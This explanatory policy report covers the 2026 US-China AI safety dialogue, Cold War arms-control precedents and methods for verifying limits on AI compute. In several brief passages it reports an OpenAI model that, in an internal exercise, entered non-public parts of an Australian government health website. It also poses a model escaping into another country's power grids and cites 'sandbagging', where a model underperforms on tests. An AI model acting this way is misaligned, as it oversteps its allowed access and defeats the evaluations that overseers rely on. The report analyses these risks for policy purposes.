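The wording is so similar that officials must have worked from a common draft. September's agreement is firmer than May's because both governments committed in writing, within a day of each other, to the same two things. *Urgent* (2026), a brief report by the state news agency Xinhua, calls these commitments a consensus reached during the visit.

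More oddly, the two governments use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement uses only "AI." For now this hardly matters, because Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But if Washington returned to the term's usual, narrower meaning, a future American official could argue that the agreement didn't cover an incident with an ordinary model.

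The dates also differ slightly, and a session in October would have fit only the American text. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count some earlier conversation, perhaps the one in New York, as part of the dialogue.

Neither government wrote much about the AI agreement. In the same set of announcements, the White House said that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028 and that a US zoo would get two pandas, but the AI passage has no numbers apart from a date. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the whole summit ran to one page, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls it light on details.

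According to the same report, the Chinese foreign ministry also said that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. If an American drone with AI on board strayed and hit a Chinese ship, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI channel or the military one. Unless the two governments settle this beforehand, each could be waiting on a different channel during a crisis.

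Beijing afterwards described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Advancing AI is different from containing its dangers, but the agreed wording, which refers to "risks and benefits," allows for both.

### A channel without instructions

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. A week after the summit, Brown (2026) still described the system as a future American proposal in the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. That suggests the leaders agreed to have a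 channel before their officials agreed on how it would work.

By mid-November the public knew little more. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public record did not show who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private, but if they haven't, these are serious gaps.

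Bessent described reportable incidents in September as AI incidents that could affect national security, and in November as a serious incident involving a government's own models. These descriptions overlap, but they can differ greatly in which incidents they cover. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

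The model was American and the target was Australian, so China's national security was not at stake. Washington would therefore have had nothing to report under the September description, but it might have had to report the break-in under the November one if officials thought it serious. A Chinese official could reasonably want to know about it, because a model that gets into an Australian network by accident could also get into a Chinese one, but an American official could just as reasonably see it as a private matter between a company and an ally.

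Open-weight models make the phrase "its models" even harder to apply. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model, alters it and uses it to shut down an American hospital. It is unclear whether Beijing would have to send a warning about a system it did not operate and might not know was in use. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this problem would mainly affect China.

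Instructions for responding to an alert matter even more. EconoTimes cites a warning from Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert might increase that risk. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had escaped into Chinese power networks, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether to believe it was an accident, whether to disconnect the networks, and whether to let American engineers help.

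Without rules, each government will report what it finds useful. It has a strong reason to send a warning when its system has already done damage in the other country, because staying silent would make it look guilty. It has much less reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory, because the report would reveal a weakness and what the model can do. So the channel is most likely to help with the incidents that are hardest to hide, and least likely to carry the early warnings that researchers worried about loss of control most want.

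### What Bessent expected from the dialogue

Bessent set out the American agenda on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

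This is the most detailed description of the dialogue that either government has given, but it comes from the American side. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority over decisions as subjects. Beijing would probably not object to either, since its own frameworks call for both and its scientists have proposed them to foreigners for years. But Chinese officials have not said in public that they will bring test methods to the talks, so the two delegations could again arrive prepared for different discussions, as they did in Geneva.

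Bessent said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide," and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, said that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

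### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the same week Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. They publicly disagreed about how to govern AI. Trump rejected global regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) records that they also held the first three-way summit of the United States, China and Russia with Vladimir Putin. The AI channel still includes only Washington and Beijing.

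The most important news came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. If he is right, the two countries have extended their 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to war in general.

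This account calls for caution because the story quotes Bessent but no Chinese official, and it cites no written text. Xi's call for human control fits Bessent's account, but Xi was speaking about AI as a whole, which is not the same as accepting a rule for the Chinese armed forces. Bessent is also the Treasury secretary, but the Pentagon would have to apply any such rule. How much the agreement matters depends on whether Beijing describes it the same way.

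It also depends on which of Bessent's statements one uses. He first said that humans must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, but later in the interview he said only that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. Suppose a commander orders an attack and sends out 500 drones that choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but it would break the first unless people also helped choose the targets. A ship's defenses that shoot down missiles faster than a sailor can react could also satisfy the second version while breaking the first.

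The second version would still rule out what frightens people most, a war that machines begin by themselves. Generals in both countries could also accept it more easily than the first, because neither country would have to give up the cheap autonomous weapons that both are buying.

### Did the November exchange take place?

It remains unclear whether officials held the exchange they had promised. As late as November 17, the governments had not announced a date for it. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. That would be a generous reading, because two presidents with a crowded agenda can endorse a principle but can't compare methods of testing a model for dangerous skills. If officials held no separate session, they let the only deadline in the September agreement pass without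 doing the work it was for.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which the leaders extended by only two months in September. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view." AI could come up again, but both countries need a trade result from Miami more urgently than an AI one.

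### How much of this binds anyone?

These commitments are not treaties and carry no penalties. They differ in what each government agreed to do and in how easily the other could notice a breach.

| Commitment | What it asks of each side | How the other would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hold talks on AI | Officials' time | At once, because no meeting would take place |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear use | Nothing that either had said it wanted to do | Probably not before a crisis |
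| Warn of serious AI incidents | Admitting embarrassing failures | Only by learning of the incident in some other way |
| Keep humans involved in major military actions, on Bessent's account | Keeping a person in the chain of command | Perhaps after an attack, from the way it unfolded |

The promise to talk is the only one that is easy to check, but it restrains neither side. The incident channel is more demanding because a government that uses it has to tell a rival something it would rather hide. But until the two governments agree on what counts as an "incident", either one can stay silent and say that the event did not qualify.

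The 2026 talks still have a better record than those of 2024, which consisted of a single meeting in Geneva with no follow-up. The present dialogue has a name, a public commitment from both governments and the attention of two leaders who keep meeting. It has also survived the American sanctions of October and the chip rules of November, whereas the 2024 talks lapsed before they faced a similar test.

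The people in charge have changed as well. In 2024 the White House and the State Department led the talks for the United States. Now Bessent leads them, opposite a vice premier who also negotiates over tariffs. This gives AI a route to the top leaders, which the Geneva talks lacked, and makes a mismatch of rank less likely. But the best-known officials in the AI talks are not specialists in AI or weapons, and they have many other interests to protect. An official who needs a tariff deal by December may not want to risk it by asking why the other side failed to report a laboratory accident.

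The two governments are no closer to agreeing to slow down than they were under Biden. Before the September summit, Trump said restraint would help China catch up, and The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant even then to add new guardrails. Xi talks more about control, but he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese models in return for limits on American ones. The United States has not asked him to, so nobody has tested whether he would.

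## What do earlier arms agreements show?

Governments that distrusted each other have limited their most important weapons several times in the past century. The agreements that worked covered things a rival could count, left neither side too far behind to catch up, and required no more inspection than both would accept. Some of these conditions hold for AI. But AI is a commercial technology that spreads by copying and changes within months, so some scholars think the old treaties are a poor guide.

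Arms control agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is mainly because the information a government must reveal to prove it isn't cheating may also show a rival how to attack it. Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because a search of Saddam Hussein's palaces could have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

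### Battleships, missiles and germs

In the Washington Naval Treaty, signed on February 6, 1922, five countries limited the total tonnage of their largest warships. The United States and Britain could each have about 500,000 tons, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total partly because a naval race would have strained its economy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan in the Pacific.

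The treaty limiting battleships needed no inspectors because shipyards took years to build each ship, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit aircraft because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

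Some of the competition then moved to other ships. As the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each, and the navies began building cruisers of that size. They needed another treaty, signed in London in 1930, to limit those. Japan left the system at the end of 1936. Still, the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. A cap on the largest AI training runs might similarly shift companies' effort toward better algorithms or running existing models for longer.

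Washington and Moscow discussed a missile freeze in 1964 but could not agree on one. In 1972 they agreed to a five-year freeze in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman give much of the credit to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos. The Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States. The freeze left it with about 2,350 launchers to America's 1,700, and Washington accepted the gap because it had more bombers and warheads. But the freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding them.

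A companion agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted missile defenses and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the treaty's supporters advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. People who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could therefore support the same treaty.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could be hidden from satellites. In the early talks the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production plant, where a sensor at the exit could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded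 that their generals were using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. China had never joined the treaty, and by then it had many missiles of the kind it banned.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons without giving anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, then secretly built a vast germ-weapons program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

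Inspectors might miss a biological weapons program, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. But inspections have a good record with nuclear material, which is easier to track. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements, although they faced only a few serious attempts to cheat. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections.

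### China's record on arms control

China has refused to accept nuclear limits while its arsenal is much smaller than America's. In 2020 the United States urged China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would take part "the next day" if the Americans agreed to come down to China's level, but that everyone knew they wouldn't (Associated Press, 2020). He put the American arsenal at about 6,000 warheads, some 20 times the size of China's, the Chinese state broadcaster reported (CGTN, *Fu Cong*, 2020).

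Those figures imply about 300 Chinese warheads. China now has around 620, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. SIPRI adds that even 1,000 by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. If Beijing treated AI the same way, it would reject any agreement that froze an American lead and keep building until it caught up.

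China's position may have softened a little. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the three leaders set no limits, and the five officially recognized nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

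Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to end them, to win concessions. Some evidence supports this. China met the United States for nuclear talks in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. It could end the AI dialogue for a similar reason.

China has been more willing to accept rules that treat the great powers alike. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although neither China nor the United States has ratified it. In 1997 it became an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared its former weapons facilities, and opened its chemical plants to international inspectors. The convention may be the most encouraging Chinese precedent for AI, because its inspections cover a large commercial industry. Chemical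 companies worried about their trade secrets, as AI companies would, and governments limited the inspections to protect those secrets.

The test ban shows how hard it is to enforce a limit of zero. The United States says China set off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020. The treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations was meant to detect explosions 100 times that size or larger. The two governments have talked quietly about the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but public evidence has not settled it. AI negotiators would do better to set a limit high enough for inspectors to detect violations.

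### The 2015 hacking pledge

The closest precedent for an AI agreement may be the promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made on September 25, 2015. They said neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The pledge concerned software and private companies, provided for no inspections, and did not cover ordinary spying.

In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them at American organizations. The monthly number it recorded fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

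Most of the fall in Chinese hacking came before Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged at their 2015 summit not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The fall began in mid-2014, shortly after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial spying. The security firm FireEye attributes it to American pressure, public exposure of the hackers, and Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and campaign against corruption. Washington also threatened sanctions just before the summit. After the pledge, 13 Chinese groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

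The size of the decline is uncertain too. FireEye sees mainly its own customers' networks, and it would mistake stealthier hackers for fewer hackers. An expert quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. But American intelligence officials quietly agreed that attacks had fallen, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

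The improvement after the pledge lasted at most about three years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a hacking campaign against companies, which had continued into 2018. China seems to have held back while the United States could identify the hackers and credibly threatened to punish them.

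### How well does AI fit the pattern?

In the successful cases, both sides feared the competition itself. In 1922 they feared its cost, and in 1972 and 1987 they also feared nuclear war. The Soviet Union signed treaties even though it wanted to change the international order. This is evidence against Trachtenberg's (2025) claim in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to change that order and the United States wants to preserve it. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible even when relations are tense, though shared interests alone may not be enough.

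AI gives rivals one more reason for restraint because, unlike a missile, it could escape its owner's control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds this danger to two familiar from earlier arms races, losing the race and provoking a war. But the danger of losing control can restrain only governments that believe in it, and so far the fear that Washington and Beijing clearly share is of hackers and terrorists using powerful models.

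Rough parity helps, but the two sides don't have to be equal in everything. Under SALT I, the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads. An AI agreement could let the United States keep more chips while giving China something it valued more. Unequal terms can break down when a country's politics change, though. Japan accepted a lower ratio in the naval treaty when moderates had influence and rejected it once nationalists dominated its politics.

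Large data centers, like battleships, take time to build and are hard to hide. A finished model, like a germ, is easy to multiply and can't be seen by satellite. The INF Treaty worked partly because each side could watch the other destroy its missiles. If a company deleted a model in front of inspectors, they still wouldn't know whether it had kept a copy. This favors limits on building new models over promises to give up existing ones.

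Inspectors in a data center could also learn things unrelated to a treaty, because the building may hold a company's algorithms, its customers' records and work for the armed forces. History suggests that two governments could agree sooner on a sensor that checks one specific fact, like the one at the missile plant, than on a general right to look around.

Speed is a harder problem. Coe and Vaynman's model gives a condition for a deal without inspections, which can be written as

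δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

δ is again the weight on the next period, and λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds within a period. If the program has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. S is the joint gain from the deal, G is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the program. Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1.

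| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | Even certain detection is not enough |

In the last case, the cheater too often succeeds before its rival can respond. A battleship belongs near the top of the table because it took years to build, while an AI system that could deliver a lasting advantage after a few months of secret work would belong near the bottom. Negotiation is also slow. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and several generations of frontier models could be released in that time, so an AI treaty would need a quick way to update its limits.

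An AI agreement may differ most from the earlier ones in its domestic support. The naval treaty saved governments money, but a limit on AI would threaten the investments of some of the world's richest companies. Soviet leaders could overrule their generals, who had no private investors behind them. An American president would have to persuade Congress and the companies, and Chinese leaders would have to restrain firms and provinces that they have encouraged to build.

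### Does the comparison mislead?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give the strongest reason to doubt that. They studied 24 military technologies, asking how easily outsiders could distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology was integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

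Long-range missiles suit arms control because they are easy to recognize and have few other uses. Nuclear fuel is harder to control, because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb. But countries can accept inspectors there because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their other forces. When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone," where almost no agreement has succeeded.

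Vaynman and Volpe's main example of a technology that is hard to restrict is anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian, and American officials feared that Soviet satellites concealed weapons. Inspections could have helped, but the Reagan administration thought they would expose too many military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same problem with AI. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and inspections could reveal too much because almost everything a country does may come to depend on AI.

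Their argument is persuasive about bans on military AI, but less so about a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the world wars, which was to ban the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A cap on frontier training would do much less economic damage because people could keep using existing models, though AI companies would still lose a great deal.

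Baker also thinks governments could make inspections of AI chips tolerable. Nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of data centers is less sensitive. He estimates that inspecting chips would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections countries already accept, or less. His optimism depends on preparation, including ways to check chips without exposing private data. He recommends starting with a limited system because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, though the nuclear powers had decades to improve theirs.

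Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what governments do with a technology instead of what they possess. The 2015 US–China pledge against stealing trade secrets by hacking did this, as would a ban on AI attacks on power grids. Such rules would require far less intrusive inspection, but each side would discover a violation only after the damage. Governments can tolerate that delay when the damage is a stolen trade secret, but not when a model has escaped human control.

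## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

Each government could probably spot a very large new data center in the other country today, but it could not tell whether the chips inside were training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. Telling the difference would take equipment that nobody has yet built and tested on a large scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, judges that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Better algorithms will make verification harder in the meantime.

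### What inspectors would need to know

To verify a slowdown, each side would need to know how many AI chips the other has, where they are, what they are computing and how capable the resulting models are. Each government would declare these facts and let the other check them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes four ways to cheat. A government could give a false account of a training run, describe a run truthfully and hope nobody noticed it broke the rules, use declared chips for undeclared work, or own chips it never declared.

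A cheater would choose whichever of these violations was hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chips, a cheater would hide chips and face a 20% risk of being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect hidden chips to be the weak point. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns of threats to human survival, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles to a treaty.

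### The size of a large training run

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second and would finish the run in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. A hundred thousand chips would finish in about 29 days.

A chip of this kind is about as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 100,000 would draw about 100 MW. A nine-month run on the smaller cluster and a one-month run on the larger one would each use about 70 million kilowatt-hours. The larger cluster is much easier to see, but the other side would have only one month to notice it and respond.

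### Ways of checking

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Does it work today? | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and where chips are now | Partly | Customers and orders |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centers | Small or disguised sites, and what chips compute | Yes, for large sites | Few |
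| Inspectors | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | What the chips compute | Yes, with both governments' consent | Site layouts and nearby military work |
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip processed | Chips without reliable features | Not against a determined state | Few if secure, nearly everything if not |
| Network recorders and power sensors | Whether activity fits the declared work | Small undeclared jobs and hidden sites | Only in research | Data traffic, unless the devices protect it |
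| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared run was genuine | Undeclared runs | Only in research | The model, its data and its code |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Yes, with unknown reliability | Whatever staff know |
| Intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever spies fail to find | Yes, with unknown reliability | The spying country's sources |

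### Counting chips and finding data centers

New chips are the easiest to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center and, in the worst case, halt production. Chinese factories would have to open their records too, because outside estimates of Huawei's output differ widely.

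Older chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and there is no evidence that anyone has assembled one. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to specific data centers, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

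Response times could also help show where a chip is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers in known places. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. The paper classes the method as new but not invasive. The method would also help enforce export controls, which gives Washington a reason to develop it even without a treaty but may make Beijing distrust it.

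Auditors could also ask cloud companies how much computing power each customer rents, but this would intrude more on the customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between cloud companies and banks, which regulators use to monitor the movement of money. The comparison fails when a developer owns its chips, because no intermediary sees what the developer does with them.

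A large data center can be recognized in satellite images by its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's.

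The 10 MW limit comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the study did not test sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records can narrow the search for data centers, which draw power steadily day and night, as do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. The records also come from utilities in the country under suspicion, which might falsify them.

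### Finding out what the chips are doing

An inspector inside a data center can count chips and look for hidden rooms, but a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one translating text. Inspectors are still essential because somebody has to confirm that cameras, seals and recording devices are in place and unaltered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses such equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with the needs of AI inspectors.

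The chips themselves could record what they compute. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data the chip processed. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

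A test is much easier between willing partners than between rivals. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a highly certified Intel component. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can examine the entire structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. Beijing couldn't be sure that an Nvidia chip reported only what the treaty required, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

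Separate recording devices avoid some of these problems, because the two governments could design them together, and older chip factories could make them. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough to build and install some kinds. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the most revealing kind, which would record all traffic between individual chips. Manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Recorders farther from the chips would be easier to add but would capture less traffic.

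*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would still have to work out whether that activity was allowed. They would learn nothing about undeclared chips.

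Power sensors are simpler but less precise. They could reveal a large diversion of computing power by showing that a cluster used more electricity than its declared work required, but they might miss a small one. If the measurement could be wrong by 5%, for example, a sensor might not detect the diversion of 5,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Those 5,000 chips could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in about 580 days.

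Re-running part of a declared training run gives much stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get nearly the same result. If 5% of the intervals are misreported, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 1% are misreported, the chance falls to 45%. In a run with 10,000 intervals, 60 checks repeat only 0.6% of the work.

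These figures hold only if inspectors recognize a false interval when they re-run it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fabricate records that pass the test, and that researchers have not finished developing defenses against this. Even a perfect test would verify only the run the developer declared.

### People who might talk

Hiding a large violation would require many people to keep quiet. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper named 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real chances could be much lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

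Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings between staff and inspectors. These measures need little preparation compared with new chips or sensors, but each government would have to let its citizens tell a rival about some of its most sensitive projects. Another problem is that as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

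Each side's intelligence agencies could check on the other without its permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that accuses its rival may have to choose between showing its evidence and protecting its source. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to play a large part in verifying any deal made before the technical methods are ready.

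### How capable is the model?

Counting operations shows how much computation went into a model but not what it can do. To find out, inspectors would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. They would also have to confirm that they were testing the same model the developer was using.

Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging," in which a model performs worse than it could, among the unsolved problems of testing. A model that scores poorly may therefore still have the ability being tested. If inspectors publish their test questions, a developer can also prepare a model to pass, but if they keep the questions secret, the developer may fear that the test program will be used to steal the model.

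### Inspection without giving away secrets

The more a check reveals about what the chips are computing, the more a rival could learn from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led Harack's report, notes that a method suitable for road traffic data may be unacceptable for state secrets. A frontier model's weights can be worth stealing for commercial and military reasons, and a thief gets the full benefit of the training run.

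Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both governments would build and guard together. A developer's own data center would first produce short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that fix the contents of its records without revealing them. The developer would later bring the full records to the shared center, where the codes would show whether anyone had changed the records. Computers there would run the agreed tests and release only the results.

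Strict limits on what data leaves the center would make it very difficult to steal a model. If a model takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, the 1,000 bits in a thousand pass-or-fail answers are far too few to reconstruct it. In Baker and colleagues' version, the country under inspection controls what leaves, and the inspecting country makes sure that the computers run the tests correctly. Nobody has yet built such a center for two hostile governments.

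It would also still show each government where the other's large data centers were and how much computing power they had. If a data center also served the armed forces, its owner might refuse any monitoring. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment. They expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of work.

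Some verification tools would also give inspectors dangerous power. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive proof of compliance, which would prevent violations as well as detect them. But whoever controlled the approval system might be able to shut down much of the other country's AI. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, though it could slow the response to a real violation.

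### Why a fixed limit wears out

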